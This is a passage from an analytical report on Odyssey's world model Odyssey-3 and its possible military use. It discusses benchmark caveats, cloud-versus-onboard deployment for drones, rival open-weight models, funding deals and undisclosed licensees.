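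Even the order of the models on this benchmark calls for some caution. After Rädsch and colleagues corrected the original test, the old and new rankings of their six models agreed only moderately. The rank correlation was 0.46, so roughly 4 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. Odyssey's lead on the corrected test is still better evidence than a lead on the original would have been.

WorldMark comes closer to what Odyssey sells, because it evaluates generated environments rather than physics experiments. Odyssey ran the evaluation itself and reported first place in three of four categories:

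- 77.2 for stylized environments in first person
- 79.0 for realistic environments in third person
- 76.3 for stylized environments in third person

The missing category is presumably realistic first-person environments. A military user would probably care about this category most, because it matches the view from a drone's or robot's own camera. Neither Popa nor 杨 gives Odyssey's or its rivals' scores there, and Odyssey may have come a close second.

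An agency can learn little about control from either benchmark result. The physics experiments show the model events such as a falling domino but don't require it to choose an action. A model could do well on both benchmarks and still wrongly predict how a drone will respond to a gust of wind. The experiments that Motamed and colleagues filmed for the original benchmark also have no opponent who sets out decoys, jams a signal or hides a vehicle under a net. They were filmed with ordinary cameras, so a good score doesn't measure how well a model handles infrared or radar images.

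### A drone's brain in the cloud

Where the model runs may be a bigger obstacle to military use than its accuracy. Cameron expects most robots to be controlled by models in the cloud, through connections such as Starlink, the satellite internet service. He doubts that world models small enough to run on the robot will become the norm, because local hardware would always limit them. He argues that factories can use cables and Wi-Fi, and that slowness is acceptable in a household robot.

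A military drone often has neither a dependable connection nor time to spare. While it waits for an answer, it covers

distance = speed × delay

A drone flying at 15 meters per second travels 3 meters during a 0.2-second delay, enough to hit a wall indoors. If the model runs in a distant data center, an enemy could also cut the drone off from it entirely by jamming the radio link. Tran's case for world models in drones depends on the drone understanding its surroundings with its own sensors when GPS fails, but a remote model would make the drone rely on another vulnerable signal.

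Odyssey-3 is small enough to run outside the cloud. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, its 14 billion parameters take up 28 gigabytes, which an agency's own servers could easily hold. Fitting the model on a small drone would be harder, but engineers could train a smaller model to imitate it. Cameron expects large world models to train the next generation of small ones, so his preference for the cloud is partly commercial and could change for a customer with different needs.

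Some rivals already let customers run models themselves. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), released on September 22, is half the size of Odyssey-3 and has open weights, so anyone can download it. The company first trained it on video, images and audio, then adapted it to predict actions. The model set a record on RoboLab-120, a benchmark for robot control, and ran up to 3.95 times faster than the previous best open model. Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026), released in June, also combines video generation, simulation and control in one family of models. An adapted version ranked first for control on another benchmark, RoboArena.

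Odyssey is therefore not the only source of a model that both simulates and acts. An agency that needs to work offline might find an open model more practical, even if it predicts physics less well. An adversary can download the same model. Odyssey's rivals also have more financial backing than before. In September, AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion, more than five times Odyssey's valuation. AMD's venture arm had backed Odyssey in June.

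Odyssey has also moved closer to Amazon. In early December it presented Odyssey-3 at AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas and said it had trained the model on Amazon's Trainium3 chips. The two companies reported utilization above 85% in the most demanding part of the work and 3.5 times better performance per dollar. Both figures are higher than Amazon's earlier ones, but the source does not give the baseline for the cost comparison.

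Running the model is still expensive for simple jobs. The lamp task cost about 20 cents in computing. That would hardly matter for a drone that costs thousands of dollars, but a million practice attempts at the same price would cost $200,000. Cameron expects the cost to fall as Odyssey gets better at serving the model.

### Customers and statements since the launch

By December, Odyssey had licensed Odyssey-3 to more than ten major physical AI companies in about two months. Flexion is the only user that Popa names, and 송 names no licensees. Popa, 杨 and 송 mention no defense or intelligence customer, no version for a government cloud, no policy on military use and no new statement from In-Q-Tel about its investment.

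The licenses could still lead to military use even if Odyssey has no government contract. A drone maker could license the model for commercial work, then sell the finished drone to an army. Odyssey's name might not appear in any public record of that purchase.

Odyssey still includes defense in its plans. In an interview published after the June round, with a transcript titled *World Models*, Cameron said that the winner in world models would be the company most willing to explore every application, and named defense along with cars, robotics, gaming, healthcare and energy. The episode page, Masters of Scale's *What comes after large language models (Odyssey's Oliver Cameron)*, lists In-Q-Tel among Odyssey's backers, between AMD and the computer scientist Jeff Dean, without further explanation.
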